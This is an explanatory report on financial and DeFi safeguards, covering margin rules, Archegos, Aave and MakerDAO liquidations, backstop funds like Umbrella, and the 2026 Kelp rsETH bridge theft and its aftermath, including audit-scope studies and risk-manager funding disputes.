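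The London Metal Exchange's margin rules are a more direct example of a safeguard that did not bind when it became inconvenient. When the price of nickel more than doubled in March 2022, the exchange feared that several members would default if its clearing house collected almost $20 billion of margin, so it cancelled a day's trades instead. The decision may have prevented those defaults, but it also took profits from traders on the other side.

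The collapse of Archegos in March 2021 showed how much banks could lose where margin rules did not yet apply. Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, used total return swaps, in which a bank pays a customer the gains on a share and the customer pays the bank for any losses. These let Hwang bet on a few companies without owning their shares, and no bank could see all his positions. Credit Suisse had accepted margin of about 7.5% on many of its swaps with Archegos. ViacomCBS, one of Archegos's largest positions, lost about half its value in a week. Banks lost more than $10 billion in total, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

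When Archegos collapsed in 2021, initial margin rules covered only groups with at least €750 billion of uncleared derivatives, while Archegos's positions peaked at around $160 billion. The SEC's own margin rules for swaps on individual shares did not take effect until that October. The pandemic delay to the next phase of the initial margin rules probably made no difference, because Archegos had been much smaller when that phase was originally due to begin. The case is strong evidence that banks will still compete by accepting too little margin when the law allows it. It is weaker evidence for clearing, since a CCP might have struggled to close out such large positions in a few shares.

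### Exemptions and national differences

Companies outside finance won the broadest exemption. Airlines and manufacturers argued that they used derivatives to hedge ordinary business risks and did not threaten the financial system. Dodd-Frank let them leave such hedges uncleared, and in 2015 Congress also exempted them from the margin rules on uncleared swaps. EMIR exempts non-financial companies whose positions stay below set limits. The FSB evidence partly supports these exemptions, because small users face high fixed costs and their clearing adds less to financial stability.

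European pension funds avoided compulsory clearing until 2023 because they hold mostly bonds, while CCPs usually demand cash for variation margin. The British crisis of 2022 showed that this difficulty was real, but also that pension funds could disrupt a market. Currency traders kept a larger exemption. In 2012 the US Treasury excluded physically settled currency swaps and forwards from most of Title VII, and the Basel standard also exempts them. According to the BIS, currency forwards and swaps maturing within a year had a notional value of $100 trillion in June 2025, though not all of them qualify for the exemptions.

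Large dealers supported some reforms and resisted others. They already cleared many of their own trades by choice, and compulsory clearing gave them new business clearing trades for customers, most of whom have to reach a CCP through a bank. Electronic trading was less attractive to them, since it makes a dealer's prices easier to compare. In 2014, after heavy lobbying by large banks, Congress repealed most of a Dodd-Frank provision that would have pushed many swaps out of insured banks.

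National governments also moved at different speeds. In mid-2017, ten of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions still had not brought in the agreed margin rules for uncleared trades, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB reports on reforms to OTC derivatives markets* (2017). Mexico and India applied their initial margin requirements only in 2025, and Argentina has not implemented the framework. The FSB's *OTC derivatives market reforms* (2022) counted 17 jurisdictions with clearing requirements but only 13 with rules on platform trading.

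After Brexit, the EU worried about relying on London to clear euro contracts, so it now requires some firms to keep an active account at a clearing house inside the EU. The European Commission set out the conditions in October 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Clearing and settlement*. The share of euro swaps cleared by Eurex in Frankfurt nearly doubled in a year but was still only 6.9% in early 2026, according to Clarus' *Q1 2026 cleared rates swap volumes and CCP share*. The policy gives European authorities more control over a clearing house they may have to rescue. It also splits netting between clearing houses, so a dealer with offsetting swaps in London and Frankfurt may have to post margin on both.

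## How does a DeFi lending protocol protect itself?

A DeFi lending protocol protects itself mainly by requiring collateral worth more than each loan and letting anyone earn a fee by seizing part of the collateral when its price falls too far. This has worked in most price falls, but it depends on correct prices, an uncongested blockchain, and traders who have cash and choose to seize the collateral. The funds meant to cover the remaining losses are small and have not yet paid for a large loss.

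Lenders cannot sue a borrower they know only by a blockchain address, so the collateral has to exceed the debt at all times, including nights and weekends. Developers therefore write the protection into the smart contract.

Relying on collateral has drawbacks even when it works. BIS's *DeFi lending* (2022) points out that it limits credit to people who already own assets. It also makes lending procyclical, because when prices fall, protocols sell collateral, which can push prices down further.

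### One loan from deposit to bad debt

Aave, one of the largest lending protocols, gives each borrower a health factor:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) / debt

Aave's token holders set the liquidation threshold for each asset. Suppose the threshold for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, is 80%, and a borrower deposits 10 ether at $2,000 each and owes $14,000. The health factor is the value of the collateral times the threshold, divided by the debt, which here is $16,000/$14,000, or about 1.14. The loan can be liquidated when the health factor drops below 1, which happens when ether falls below $1,750.

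At $1,700 the health factor is 0.97. According to Aave's *Health Factor*, anyone can now repay up to half of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. If the bonus is 5%, a liquidator who repays $7,000 receives $7,350 of ether. The borrower keeps $9,650 of ether and still owes $7,000, and the health factor rises to 1.10. If the health factor had fallen to 0.95 or below, liquidators could have repaid the whole debt.

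*Measuring DeFi Risk* (2026) notes that the bonus makes liquidation cost the borrower more than a traditional margin call, so borrowers are often better off closing their loans before they are liquidated. But the protocol needs the bonus because nobody is obliged to liquidate loans.

If ether instead drops straight to $1,300, the collateral is worth $13,000, which is $1,000 less than the loan. Liquidators still take their bonus, so they will repay only $12,381 in exchange for the $13,000 of ether, leaving $1,619 of bad debt. The borrower has no reason to repay it, so depositors lose that money unless someone else covers it.

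The bonus can create bad debt where none existed. With ether at $1,450, the collateral is worth $500 more than the debt, but repaying the full debt would entitle liquidators to $14,700 of ether and there is only $14,500. If they take all of it, they leave $190 of debt with no collateral. *Toxic Liquidation Spirals* (2022) analyses this problem, with a $1.78 million loss at Aave as its case study, and considers stopping liquidations beyond a certain point or adjusting the bonus as a loan gets worse. A smaller bonus would use up less collateral but might attract no liquidators.

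In this example, liquidators can clear the loan without loss only while ether is between $1,750 and $1,470. That 16% gap serves the same purpose as initial margin, but a DeFi protocol relies on automated trading programs to close the position much faster than the ten days the Basel standard allows.

Those programs belong to a fairly small group. In a sample of 18,750 liquidations on Aave's Ethereum market, *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) found that five liquidators carried out 46%. Liquidators also have little reason to close tiny loans. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) calculated that if closing a loan cost $100 in transaction fees, 32% of the positions on Compound, another lending protocol, would not be worth closing. Those positions involved trivial sums, but Aave now requires a partial liquidation to leave at least $1,000 of both collateral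 and debt, or clear the loan completely.

### MakerDAO in March 2020

MakerDAO once had too few liquidators. Its users locked ether in accounts called vaults and borrowed Dai, a stablecoin (a crypto-asset designed to hold a steady value) pegged to one dollar. If a vault's collateral fell too low, the protocol auctioned the ether for Dai. The liquidators, known as keepers, bid using automated programs.

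On 12 and 13 March 2020, as the pandemic hit financial markets, ether lost more than half its value. So many people tried to trade that transaction fees soared and many transactions arrived late or failed. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) says that the crash triggered 4,447 auctions from around 1,200 vaults, but only about four keepers were active. One, run by the Maker Foundation, could not bid for several hours because of technical problems. Another ran out of Dai, which had become so scarce that its price reached $1.13. The other two began bidding almost nothing, and often won. ForkLog, a crypto news site, cites a count of 1,462 auctions won this way. The winners took about $8.3 million of ether.

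The auctions left the protocol about 5.4 million Dai short. Under MakerDAO's rules, holders of its governance token, MKR, bore this loss. The protocol automatically created and sold new MKR, which diluted the existing holders' stakes. By 29 March it had raised 5.3 million Dai by selling 20,980 MKR. Crowdfund Insider reported that the investment firm Paradigm bought 68% of the tokens. The backstop worked only because investors, none of whom had promised to buy MKR, still wanted it just after the protocol had failed.

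A MakerDAO borrower should get back any ether left after an auction covers the debt and a penalty, but some borrowers whose ether sold for almost nothing lost all of it. MakerDAO's token holders decided not to compensate them, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash*.

Token holders changed the rules within weeks. According to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, they raised the maximum amount of ether in one auction from 50 to 500 and made auctions longer. Selling the same amount of ether then took fewer transactions, and rival bidders had more time to get their bids through a congested network. Token holders gave themselves the power to suspend auctions immediately, and accepted the stablecoin USDC as collateral so that the protocol would depend less on the price of ether. They rejected a complete shutdown.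 MakerDAO later replaced the auction system. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, concluded that the community seemed to have fixed most of the problems behind the failure, though the new auctions needed further study.

No legislature could have acted so quickly. But the new rules made it easier and safer to bid without obliging anyone to do so.

### Wrong prices and automatic settings

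A smart contract cannot look up the price of ether, so it relies on an oracle, a service that supplies outside data. If the oracle's price is too high, people can borrow more than their collateral is worth, and if it is too low, the protocol liquidates sound loans.

Aave made the second mistake on 10 March 2026 with wstETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards and so slowly gains value against ordinary ether. To stop anyone from inflating the token's price and borrowing too much, Aave's oracle limits how quickly the price it reports can rise. It calculates the limit from an earlier exchange rate and the date of that rate. A new automated program run by Chaos Labs, a risk firm, tried to update both. A separate safeguard prevented the stored rate from rising by more than 3% in three days, so the program updated the date but only part of the rate change. The resulting limit was below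 the true price.

The error undervalued wstETH by only about 2.85%, according to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*. But people who borrow one kind of ether against another often keep a very thin buffer, because the two prices normally move together. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that liquidators took about $26 million of wstETH from 34 accounts. Aave suffered no bad debt, and the founder of Chaos Labs promised full refunds.

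Each safeguard worked as intended, and the loss came from how the safeguards interacted. LlamaRisk, another risk firm that works for Aave, argued that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have caught the error. It also said that outsiders could not check the program because part of its code was private. LlamaRisk had an interest in making these criticisms, since it used the same post to ask for the power to co-sign such changes. But the case for testing doesn't depend on LlamaRisk's motives, because the error would have appeared in every trial run.

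Protocols automate these settings because a vote of token holders takes days. Aave also lets a body called the Risk Steward change some settings, such as interest rates, within fixed limits. When borrowers have taken nearly all of an asset, a high rate encourages them to repay so that depositors can withdraw. LlamaRisk reports that in February 2026 an automated program instead lowered part of the rate formula as demand for ether loans peaked. The setting stayed below its published minimum for more than 125 hours.

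### Caps and freezes

Liquidation doesn't help if the collateral suddenly becomes worthless, because nobody will repay a debt to get it. Supply and borrowing caps limit the damage. If a protocol accepts at most $100 million of a token and lends up to 75% of its value, the token's collapse can cost lenders about $75 million. But a low cap also limits how much business the protocol can do. In April 2026, Aave's caps were high enough for a thief to deposit $221 million of stolen rsETH, another ether-based token. The thief had taken it from the system that backed copies of rsETH on other blockchains.

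A freeze stops new deposits and loans but still lets borrowers repay and liquidators work. At Aave, the holders of emergency powers, known as the Guardian, began freezing rsETH 77 minutes after the theft, according to the times given in *rsETH incident* (2026) and *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026). By then, the thief had already borrowed against the rsETH.

Freezes work better when another safeguard gives the protocol time to act. A year earlier, a faulty upgrade created too many rsETH tokens. The software behind rsETH rejected the abnormal change in the token's exchange rate and restricted activity, and Aave froze the market as a precaution. *rsETH precautionary freezing 30/04/2025* (2025) reports that Aave was unaffected.

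The thief's loans also caused a shortage of ether that a freeze could not fix. By 20 April borrowers held nearly all the ether deposited in Aave's markets on five blockchains, with less than $20 left on each. Ordinary depositors could not withdraw. Liquidators could not take seized ether out of the protocol either, and had to accept a claim on the same nearly empty pool. Some would rather not bid on those terms, so a shortage of available funds can slow liquidations just when the protocol needs them.

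### Backstop funds

The incident report estimated how much bad debt loans in unrelated assets, such as stablecoins, would cause on Aave's Ethereum network if ether's price fell. A 20% fall would leave $169,000 of bad debt, and a 50% fall, similar to the one in March 2020, would leave $100.8 million. Collateral is usually enough for the smaller fall, but the larger one calls for a backstop fund, money committed in advance to cover bad debt.

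Aave's first fund, the Safety Module, dates from 2020. Holders of the AAVE governance token earned rewards for staking it, which meant locking it up and accepting that the protocol might take, or "slash", some of it to cover a loss. *BGD. Aave Safety Module* explains why the design was weak. Bad debt arises in the assets people borrow, such as dollars or ether, so Aave would have had to sell the slashed tokens. Those sales would have lowered the price of AAVE and therefore the value of the rest of the fund. Slashing also required AAVE holders to vote to take their own money.

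Blockworks' *Umbrella reshapes Aave staking* notes that no stakers were slashed even after Aave incurred bad debt in 2022. The DAO chose to cover that loss itself, according to TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update*.

Umbrella, which replaced the Safety Module as Aave's main backstop in 2025, tries to solve both problems. Depositors stake their claims on the money they have lent, rather than AAVE tokens. BGD, the firm that designed Umbrella, gives an example in which people have deposited 1,000 USDC and a failed loan leaves only 900 to withdraw. Without a fund, depositors could withdraw in full until the 900 ran out, and the last to leave would get nothing. But if some depositors have staked 200 of their claims, Umbrella cancels 100 of those. The remaining claims then match the 900 available, and Aave doesn't have to sell anything.

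Aave's DAO covers bad debt up to a set limit, and stakers' funds are slashed automatically once the recorded bad debt exceeds it. For USDC loans, the limit was originally 100,000 USDC and has since grown to 1.3 million. Stakers who want to leave must give 20 days' notice, and their money remains at risk until the notice period ends.

Each fund covers one asset on one blockchain, and Aave lists funds for only four assets, all on Ethereum. This protects a USDC staker from losses on ether loans but leaves large gaps in coverage. In April 2026 the ether fund held $54 million, about 0.9% of the ether deposited in the market it covered. The incident report gives two scenarios for how the rsETH losses might be distributed. In one, Aave would have $124 million of bad debt, including $92 million in the market the fund covered. In the other, it would have $230 million, all on blockchains where Umbrella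 had no fund.

Stakers also began to leave. Within two days of the theft, 80% of the staked ether was in its notice period. Aave's service providers then proposed pausing the fund, which would have blocked both withdrawals and automatic slashing and required a vote for any later use of the money. In *[Direct-to-AIP] Pause stkwaWETH Umbrella Staked Token on Ethereum V3*, supporters argued that the fund might otherwise pay for a loss that turned out to be someone else's responsibility. Opponents replied that they had accepted a fixed risk for a fixed time, and that nobody would stake again if Aave could change the terms in a crisis.

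Both sides had reasonable concerns. A 20-day notice period is longer than liquidators need to deal with a price crash, but it may be too short to establish the losses from a theft, which can take weeks. The pause had not yet taken effect when other DeFi firms began raising money for the shortfall, and the recovery plan spared the stakers.

### How a clearing house differs

A lending protocol and a central counterparty (CCP) both take collateral, revalue positions and close out the ones that lose too much. The protocol's advantages are that it revalues continuously and anyone can inspect its loans. Two days after the rsETH theft, the incident report had recalculated all 119 affected positions on Aave. Lehman's administrators spent years on its uncleared derivatives, though those were much harder to value than loans.

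The main disadvantage is that the protocol has no identified members to call on. A CCP's members must meet its margin calls, but a DeFi borrower has no duty to add collateral. SwapClear's members had also promised in advance to help close out a defaulter's trades, while MakerDAO's keepers had made no such commitment. One of the four keepers ran out of money.

Once the collateral is gone, a CCP's default waterfall lets it use the surviving members' contributions and then ask them for more, whereas a protocol can slash only what its stakers have already put in. If that doesn't cover the loss, the protocol has to draw on its treasury, raise money from new investors, or leave the rest of the loss with its depositors.

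### Scoring the design

Liquidation does well on the first test, which is whether a safeguard still applies when it is inconvenient. The code treats every borrower alike, even when the price is wrong, and in March 2026 it liquidated 34 account holders on a wrong price. Umbrella does less well because its managers tried to suspend it the first time it faced a large loss. Token holders can also override the code. In May 2026 they voted to change the price of rsETH temporarily to liquidate the thief's loans, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). Few people would object to that vote, but another could protect a favoured borrower.

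Money is set aside before a loss only to the extent of the collateral, and the backstop may also be getting smaller. In June 2026, the service provider TokenLogic proposed in *[ARFC] Umbrella Parameter Update* (2026) to cut annual rewards for stakers from $8.19 million to $3.35 million and close the fund for GHO, Aave's own stablecoin. It argued that borrowing in the covered markets had fallen by 43% and that most stablecoin loans now had better collateral. This is a fair reason to hold less money against stablecoin loans. But the share of ether loans backed by the most reliable collateral had dropped from 23% to 13.8%, and TokenLogic proposed a smaller target for the ether fund too, though with a higher return to attract more stakers.

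Risk oversight is only weakly independent because the token holders who approve thresholds and caps also benefit when the protocol lends more. Liquidators are independent of the token holders, but they only act on limits that others set.

The design is weakest at sharing risk. Protocols copy one another's methods (Morpho uses much the same health factor as Aave), so they can also copy one another's mistakes. *Toxic Liquidation Spirals* found the conditions for such spirals at several major protocols. But the protocols have no common fund to cover losses, and Umbrella does not even pool money among Aave's own markets.

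Liquidation has the best record under stress. On 10 October 2025, crypto markets had their largest day of liquidations ever, according to *Signals and Spoils* (2026). Two months later, *A Cross-Chain Event-Driven Data Infrastructure for Aave Protocol Analytics and Applications* (2025) found almost no bad debt in the current version of Aave. Umbrella was not seriously tested on 10 October because the collateral covered the loans.

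## Have losses made DeFi safer?

Losses have made DeFi's code safer, but they have done much less to protect the keys, bridges and outside services that the code depends on. Outside reviews of smart contracts are now routine, but attackers stole $577 million in the two largest thefts of the first half of 2026 without exploiting a flaw in the victims' contracts. After the second theft, DeFi firms had to raise more than $300 million quickly because the existing backstop fund could not cover the loss.

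### The DAO and the spread of audits

The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum, raised about $150 million of ether in the spring of 2016. Its code paid departing investors before recording the payment, a flaw known as reentrancy. On 17 June an attacker exploited the flaw with a program that requested another payment each time ether arrived, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

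The DAO's own rules kept the stolen ether in place for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. In July most of the network switched to a version of Ethereum that moved the ether to a new contract, where investors could reclaim it. A minority objected to rewriting the record and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

Later victims could not count on having the theft reversed. A thief who sells stolen tokens within minutes mixes them with other people's property, so reversing the theft would also reverse honest trades. Developers put more effort into prevention instead, and several practices spread without a mandate. Developers hired outside firms to audit smart contracts and offered bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws rather than exploiting them. They also added timelocks, which delay an upgrade so that users can inspect it or leave first.

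*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 23,818 findings that 22 audit firms published between January 2022 and March 2026. The yearly number rose from 2,526 in 2022 to 7,412 in 2024, largely because more firms began publishing their reports. Reentrancy, the flaw exploited in The DAO, made up only 2.1% of findings, which suggests that developers have learned to avoid it. They have not eliminated it, since reentrancy still cost protocols $256 million in 14 incidents over the same period.

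### How one verifier released $292 million

Kelp issues rsETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards. Kelp's bridge lets people use rsETH on other blockchains by locking tokens in a contract on Ethereum and creating copies elsewhere. When a holder destroys a copy, the contract should release a locked token.

The contract cannot read data from another blockchain directly, so it relied on LayerZero, a messaging system in which outside verifiers confirm that each message is genuine. Each application sets the number of verifiers that must agree. Kelp required only one, run by LayerZero Labs, the company that developed the system.

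LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 6 March, when someone tricked one of the company's developers into downloading malicious code. The attackers used the developer's login sessions to reach the servers that supplied the verifier with data from other blockchains. They altered two servers to send false data to the verifier and correct data to the company's monitoring tools. On 18 April they overwhelmed an outside data provider with traffic, which left the verifier dependent on the altered servers.

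At 17:35 UTC the verifier approved a message reporting a nonexistent transfer from the Unichain blockchain, and Kelp's contract released 116,500 rsETH. The attackers did not need to steal the verifier's signing keys. Unichain had sent only 307 messages on this route and the forged one was number 308, so a second verifier with accurate data would have rejected it. The verifier also approved a forged message for another 40,000 rsETH, but Kelp had already frozen the receiving address. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, two security firms that LayerZero Labs hired, attribute the attack to North Korea.

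The thief then used Aave to turn rsETH into ether without selling it. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report* (2026), the thief deposited 89,567 rsETH, worth $221 million, and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in ether. Aave was lending up to $93 against each $100 of rsETH, according to ForkLog, so a thief could abandon the collateral and still keep most of its value.

Aave began freezing rsETH 77 minutes after the theft, according to its first notice, or about 85 minutes after, according to the later report. Chaos Labs, one of Aave's risk firms, had left twelve days earlier.

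### Two ways to divide the loss

By 20 April Kelp had recovered 40,373 rsETH. Holders on other blockchains had 152,577 copies, so 112,204 copies were unbacked. Aave could not calculate its loss until Kelp decided which holders would bear the shortfall, so it modelled two scenarios in its report.

If Kelp spread the shortfall over all rsETH, each token would lose

112,204 / (629,689 + 112,204) = 15.1%

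If only the copies on other blockchains bore it, each copy would lose

112,204 / 152,577 = 73.5%

| Who bears the shortfall | Loss per token | Aave's bad debt | Share of ether deposits lost on Mantle, the worst-hit blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rsETH holders | 15.1% | $123.7 million | 9.5% |
| Holders on other blockchains | 73.5% | $230.1 million | 71.5% |

The same number of tokens is missing in both scenarios, but the bad debt differs because a borrower's own stake absorbs the first part of any loss. Suppose a borrower owes $93 against $100 of rsETH. If the rsETH loses 15.1% of its value, the collateral is worth $84.90 and the bad debt is $8.10. If it loses 73.5%, the collateral is worth $26.50 and the bad debt is $66.50. Spreading the shortfall uses up the stakes of more borrowers and places part of the loss on people who hold rsETH without borrowing against it.

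The bad debt would fall on people who had lent ether through Aave, many of whom had probably never owned rsETH. Aave's backstop fund, Umbrella, gave them little protection. It covered only loans on Ethereum, so it would have paid nothing in the second scenario and at most $54 million in the first.

Even that $54 million was uncertain, because the owners of most of it had already asked to withdraw it. According to a risk framework later proposed at Aave, Umbrella's designers had expected the protocol to record bad debt soon after a loss. But a theft can take weeks or months to resolve, so stakers may be able to withdraw before the fund pays.

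### DeFi United

TokenLogic, which manages finances for Aave's DAO, estimated the original shortfall in rsETH's backing at about 163,000 ether. Kelp had recovered tokens covering 43,000 of that. The Arbitrum Security Council, which has emergency powers over the Arbitrum blockchain, had frozen about 31,000 ether that the thief still held there. Liquidating the thief's loans on Aave and Compound could bring in up to 14,000 more. That would leave about 75,000 ether, or roughly $170 million, for others to provide.

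A coalition of DeFi firms called DeFi United set out to raise the funds to restore rsETH. It needed about 120,000 ether at the outset because the frozen ether and the liquidation proceeds would take weeks to arrive. By 24 April, firms and individuals had pledged 14,570 ether, and Mantle had offered to lend up to 30,000. TokenLogic asked Aave's token holders to contribute 25,000 from the treasury. The coalition had raised more than $300 million by 28 April, according to The Block's *DeFi United unveils plan to restore rsETH* (2026).

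Some members of Aave's forum wanted reform before a rescue. Robby Greenfield argued that Aave had covered a smaller loss in 2022 without changing how it chose collateral, and that doing the same again would invite a larger loss. When another member objected that there might not be time, Greenfield accepted that the rescue and the reforms could proceed together if the reforms had deadlines and a budget. A later post argued that Aave had ignored warnings but should be rescued before anyone discussed the lessons. The rescue was urgent because many depositors could not withdraw their ether, but support for reform may fade once the money has arrived.

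Aave reopened borrowing against ether on 17 May, and the coalition had fully restored rsETH's backing by 25 May. The ether frozen on Arbitrum took longer to recover because the theft had been attributed to North Korea, and people with terrorism-related court judgments against the country claimed the ether as compensation.

Many of the contributors had their own interests to protect, as did the creditors who rescued Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. Mantle's ether depositors faced the largest proportional loss, and Mantle offered the largest loan. The coalition protected depositors whom Umbrella might have left exposed, but its members had no duty to contribute. A theft that threatens fewer firms might attract much less help.

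### What Aave, Kelp and LayerZero changed

LayerZero and Kelp disagreed about who was responsible for the single verifier. LayerZero Labs says Kelp had required two verifiers and reduced the number to one. Kelp replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit*. LayerZero later apologised for letting its verifier act alone on high-value transfers.

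Kelp's reliance on a single verifier was common. After the theft, the data company Dune examined about 2,665 applications on LayerZero and found that 47% relied on one, ForkLog reports. The theft therefore exposed a weak professional norm as well as Kelp's poor decision.

LayerZero Labs now refuses to act as any application's only verifier and has promised to raise the default number of verifiers to at least three. It also requires its verifier to compare data from several independent sources. These changes should make the same attack much harder, but an application can still rely on a single verifier run by another company.

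LayerZero also lost business. Kelp moved rsETH to a bridge run by Chainlink, and Solv Protocol planned to move more than $700 million of tokenised bitcoin, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack*. Losing customers gives a supplier a strong reason to improve, but that incentive comes only after somebody has suffered a loss.

Critics also blamed Aave. *Post-rsETH Collateral Framework*, a proposal on its forum, argued that the main error was to lend so much against a token that depended on several other systems. Aave had to freeze rsETH in April 2025, yet a year later it was lending up to 93% of the token's value.

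The proposed risk framework would make Aave far stricter about the assets it lists. Any bridge that carries an asset listed on Aave would need at least three independent verifiers. The issuer would need a current audit, timelocks on important changes and a bug bounty that pays at least $50,000 for a critical flaw. It would also have to state in advance which holders bear a loss, the question that delayed Aave's calculations in April. Any one of Aave's service providers could veto an asset that failed an essential requirement.

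Aave Labs' *Technical Asset Listing Framework* proposes related annual checks. Aave appears to be using both frameworks, since its forum now has a section for reviews of individual assets under them. ForkLog counts about 295 changes to Aave's risk settings since the theft.

These requirements cover more than Aave's own code, and they could influence many other projects because issuers want their tokens listed on Aave. But they are one protocol's own rules. Aave's token holders can relax them, and may want to if a rival attracts business by accepting riskier collateral.

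### What audits leave out

An audit of Kelp's contract would not normally have covered the number of verifiers. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) notes that this number was a setting, not code, and that Kelp had paid for audits. The company sells formal models of everything a system trusts as an alternative, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. Still, a reviewer could have found the danger without advanced mathematics by asking what would happen if the verifier approved a false message.

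The theft from Drift earlier that April also had little to do with faulty code. Drift is an exchange for perpetual futures, which are derivatives with no expiry date. Attackers spent weeks deceiving the people who held the keys to its multi-signature wallet. They then used the wallet's authority to change the exchange's collateral and price settings, and took $285 million.

Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, examined 135 incidents from the first half of 2026. In 68 cases, they found a public audit that predated the attack and checked whether the attackers had used something the auditors had agreed to review.

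| Where the attack occurred | Incidents | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope of every known audit | 46 | $681.0 million |
| Inside the scope of at least one audit | 20 | $35.2 million |
| Unclear | 2 | $5.1 million |

Attacks outside the audits' scope caused 94.4% of this group's losses. Kelp and Drift account for much of that, but the share is still 72.1% without them. Other cases involved a stolen signing key at the Taiko bridge and a third-party script on the website of Polymarket, a prediction market. When attackers exploited something within an audit's scope, the most relevant audit was typically 18 months old.

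The study cannot show how many thefts audits prevent, because it includes only protocols that were attacked. Audits may have removed the flaws within their scope and pushed attackers elsewhere, or their scope may have been narrow. The researchers could also have missed private audits, and only one person classified each case. Gattermayer and Kalivoda work for ack3, a security company that sells reviews covering more than the code in a normal audit, so the result supports its marketing.

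Beyer's longer comparison supports the same conclusion. It compares the audit findings with 218 incidents that cost $7.76 billion between January 2022 and March 2026. Logic errors were the most common finding, at 14.6%, but caused only 3.8% of losses. Stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and manipulated votes caused 49.6% of losses but hardly appeared in the audits. Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, warns against concluding that audits are ineffective.

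The 49.6% covers centralised exchanges as well as DeFi. These exchanges are companies that hold customers' crypto-assets for them, and thefts from them make up $2.28 billion of Beyer's total. Even if all of that came from the four causes outside normal audits, those causes would still account for $1.57 billion of the remaining $5.48 billion, or 29%. This minimum is probably too low, because Beyer's 2022 figure for the four causes is too small to include the $624 million theft from the Ronin bridge, where attackers took control of five of the nine validators' keys. Adding Ronin raises the minimum to 40%.

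### Have losses fallen?

The table below excludes four large exchange thefts that Beyer identifies: Poloniex in 2023, DMM Bitcoin and WazirX in 2024, and Bybit in 2025. The 2026 figures come from Gattermayer and colleagues.

| Period | Reported losses ($ billions) | Without the four exchange thefts ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| 2023 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 2024 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 2025 | 2.36 | 0.93 |
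| January–June 2026 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Losses were clearly much lower in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022, even though the right-hand column still includes some smaller thefts from exchanges and the two datasets use different methods. Deposits in DeFi fell steeply during 2022 but had made up much of that drop by 2025, so losses probably also declined relative to the funds at risk.

The first half of 2026 undid much of this improvement. Protocols lost about as much in six months as in all of 2025, while deposits at Aave fell from a peak of about $23.5 billion earlier in the year to $14.8 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi Protocol Aave Reinstates WETH Borrowing Capacity Across Key Markets* (2026). Losses therefore probably rose relative to the funds at risk.

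Neither change is strong evidence of a trend, because a few thefts dominate the totals. The eight largest incidents in Beyer's data caused 50.6% of all losses. Without Kelp and Drift, losses in the first half of 2026 would have been only $363 million. Losses in a given year may be low just because no very large theft succeeded.

Centralised exchanges have had even larger losses. In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance (Poireault, 2026, *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist*), more than four-fifths of the total for all 218 incidents in Beyer's data. Binance froze $3 billion of it and promised to cover every loss from its emergency fund and its own money. A single company controlled the assets and owes its customers their money, so this was not a DeFi loss. But Binance's early investigation pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, and analysts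 blamed the same North Korean group that investigators suspect in the rsETH theft.

### Why code improved first

Code review was the easiest lesson for DeFi projects to act on. A team can pay for an audit on its own before launch and publish the report to attract deposits. Anyone can then read the code and see whether the team fixed the flaws. But depositors cannot easily check how the team stores its keys, or whether its members would recognise a skilled impostor. Even a project that handles its own keys well may depend on a bridge whose staff handle theirs badly.

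Aave's new requirements are the clearest sign that protocols are beginning to examine their dependencies. Protocols have made less progress on shared funding, which would require competitors to pay every year towards one another's losses. Careful protocols would worry about subsidising careless ones, and all of them would have to agree on whose losses qualified. DeFi United avoided these arguments by raising money for one known loss. Two months after the theft, TokenLogic proposed a smaller target for Aave's own ether backstop.

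## Who pays for risk work in DeFi, and who can be held to account?

Token holders pay for most of the risk work at a large DeFi protocol, and they can change the budget or the terms by vote. The law has not settled what the firms that do this work owe depositors. Services that protect the whole sector, such as emergency help during a theft, rely heavily on donations.

### Why Chaos Labs left Aave

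Aave had two outside risk managers, Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk, until Chaos Labs announced on 6 April 2026 that it was leaving. Chaos Labs said its budget was $3 million, about 2% of Aave's 2025 revenue of $142 million, and that it had lost money on the work for three years. It wanted at least $8 million, but Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol, supported an increase to $5 million.

Part of the dispute was about workload. Aave Labs was launching V4, a new version of the protocol with different code and liquidation rules. Chaos Labs would have needed new models and monitoring for V4 while continuing to manage V3, which still held nearly all the deposits. BGD, which had engineered V3, had left five days earlier, so fewer people knew how the older system worked.

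Omer Goldberg, the firm's chief executive, also objected to the legal risk. He wrote that no regulation, safe harbour or settled law determined what a risk manager or curator owed when a protocol failed. A larger fee would not be worth accepting if one bad setting could expose the firm to unlimited claims.

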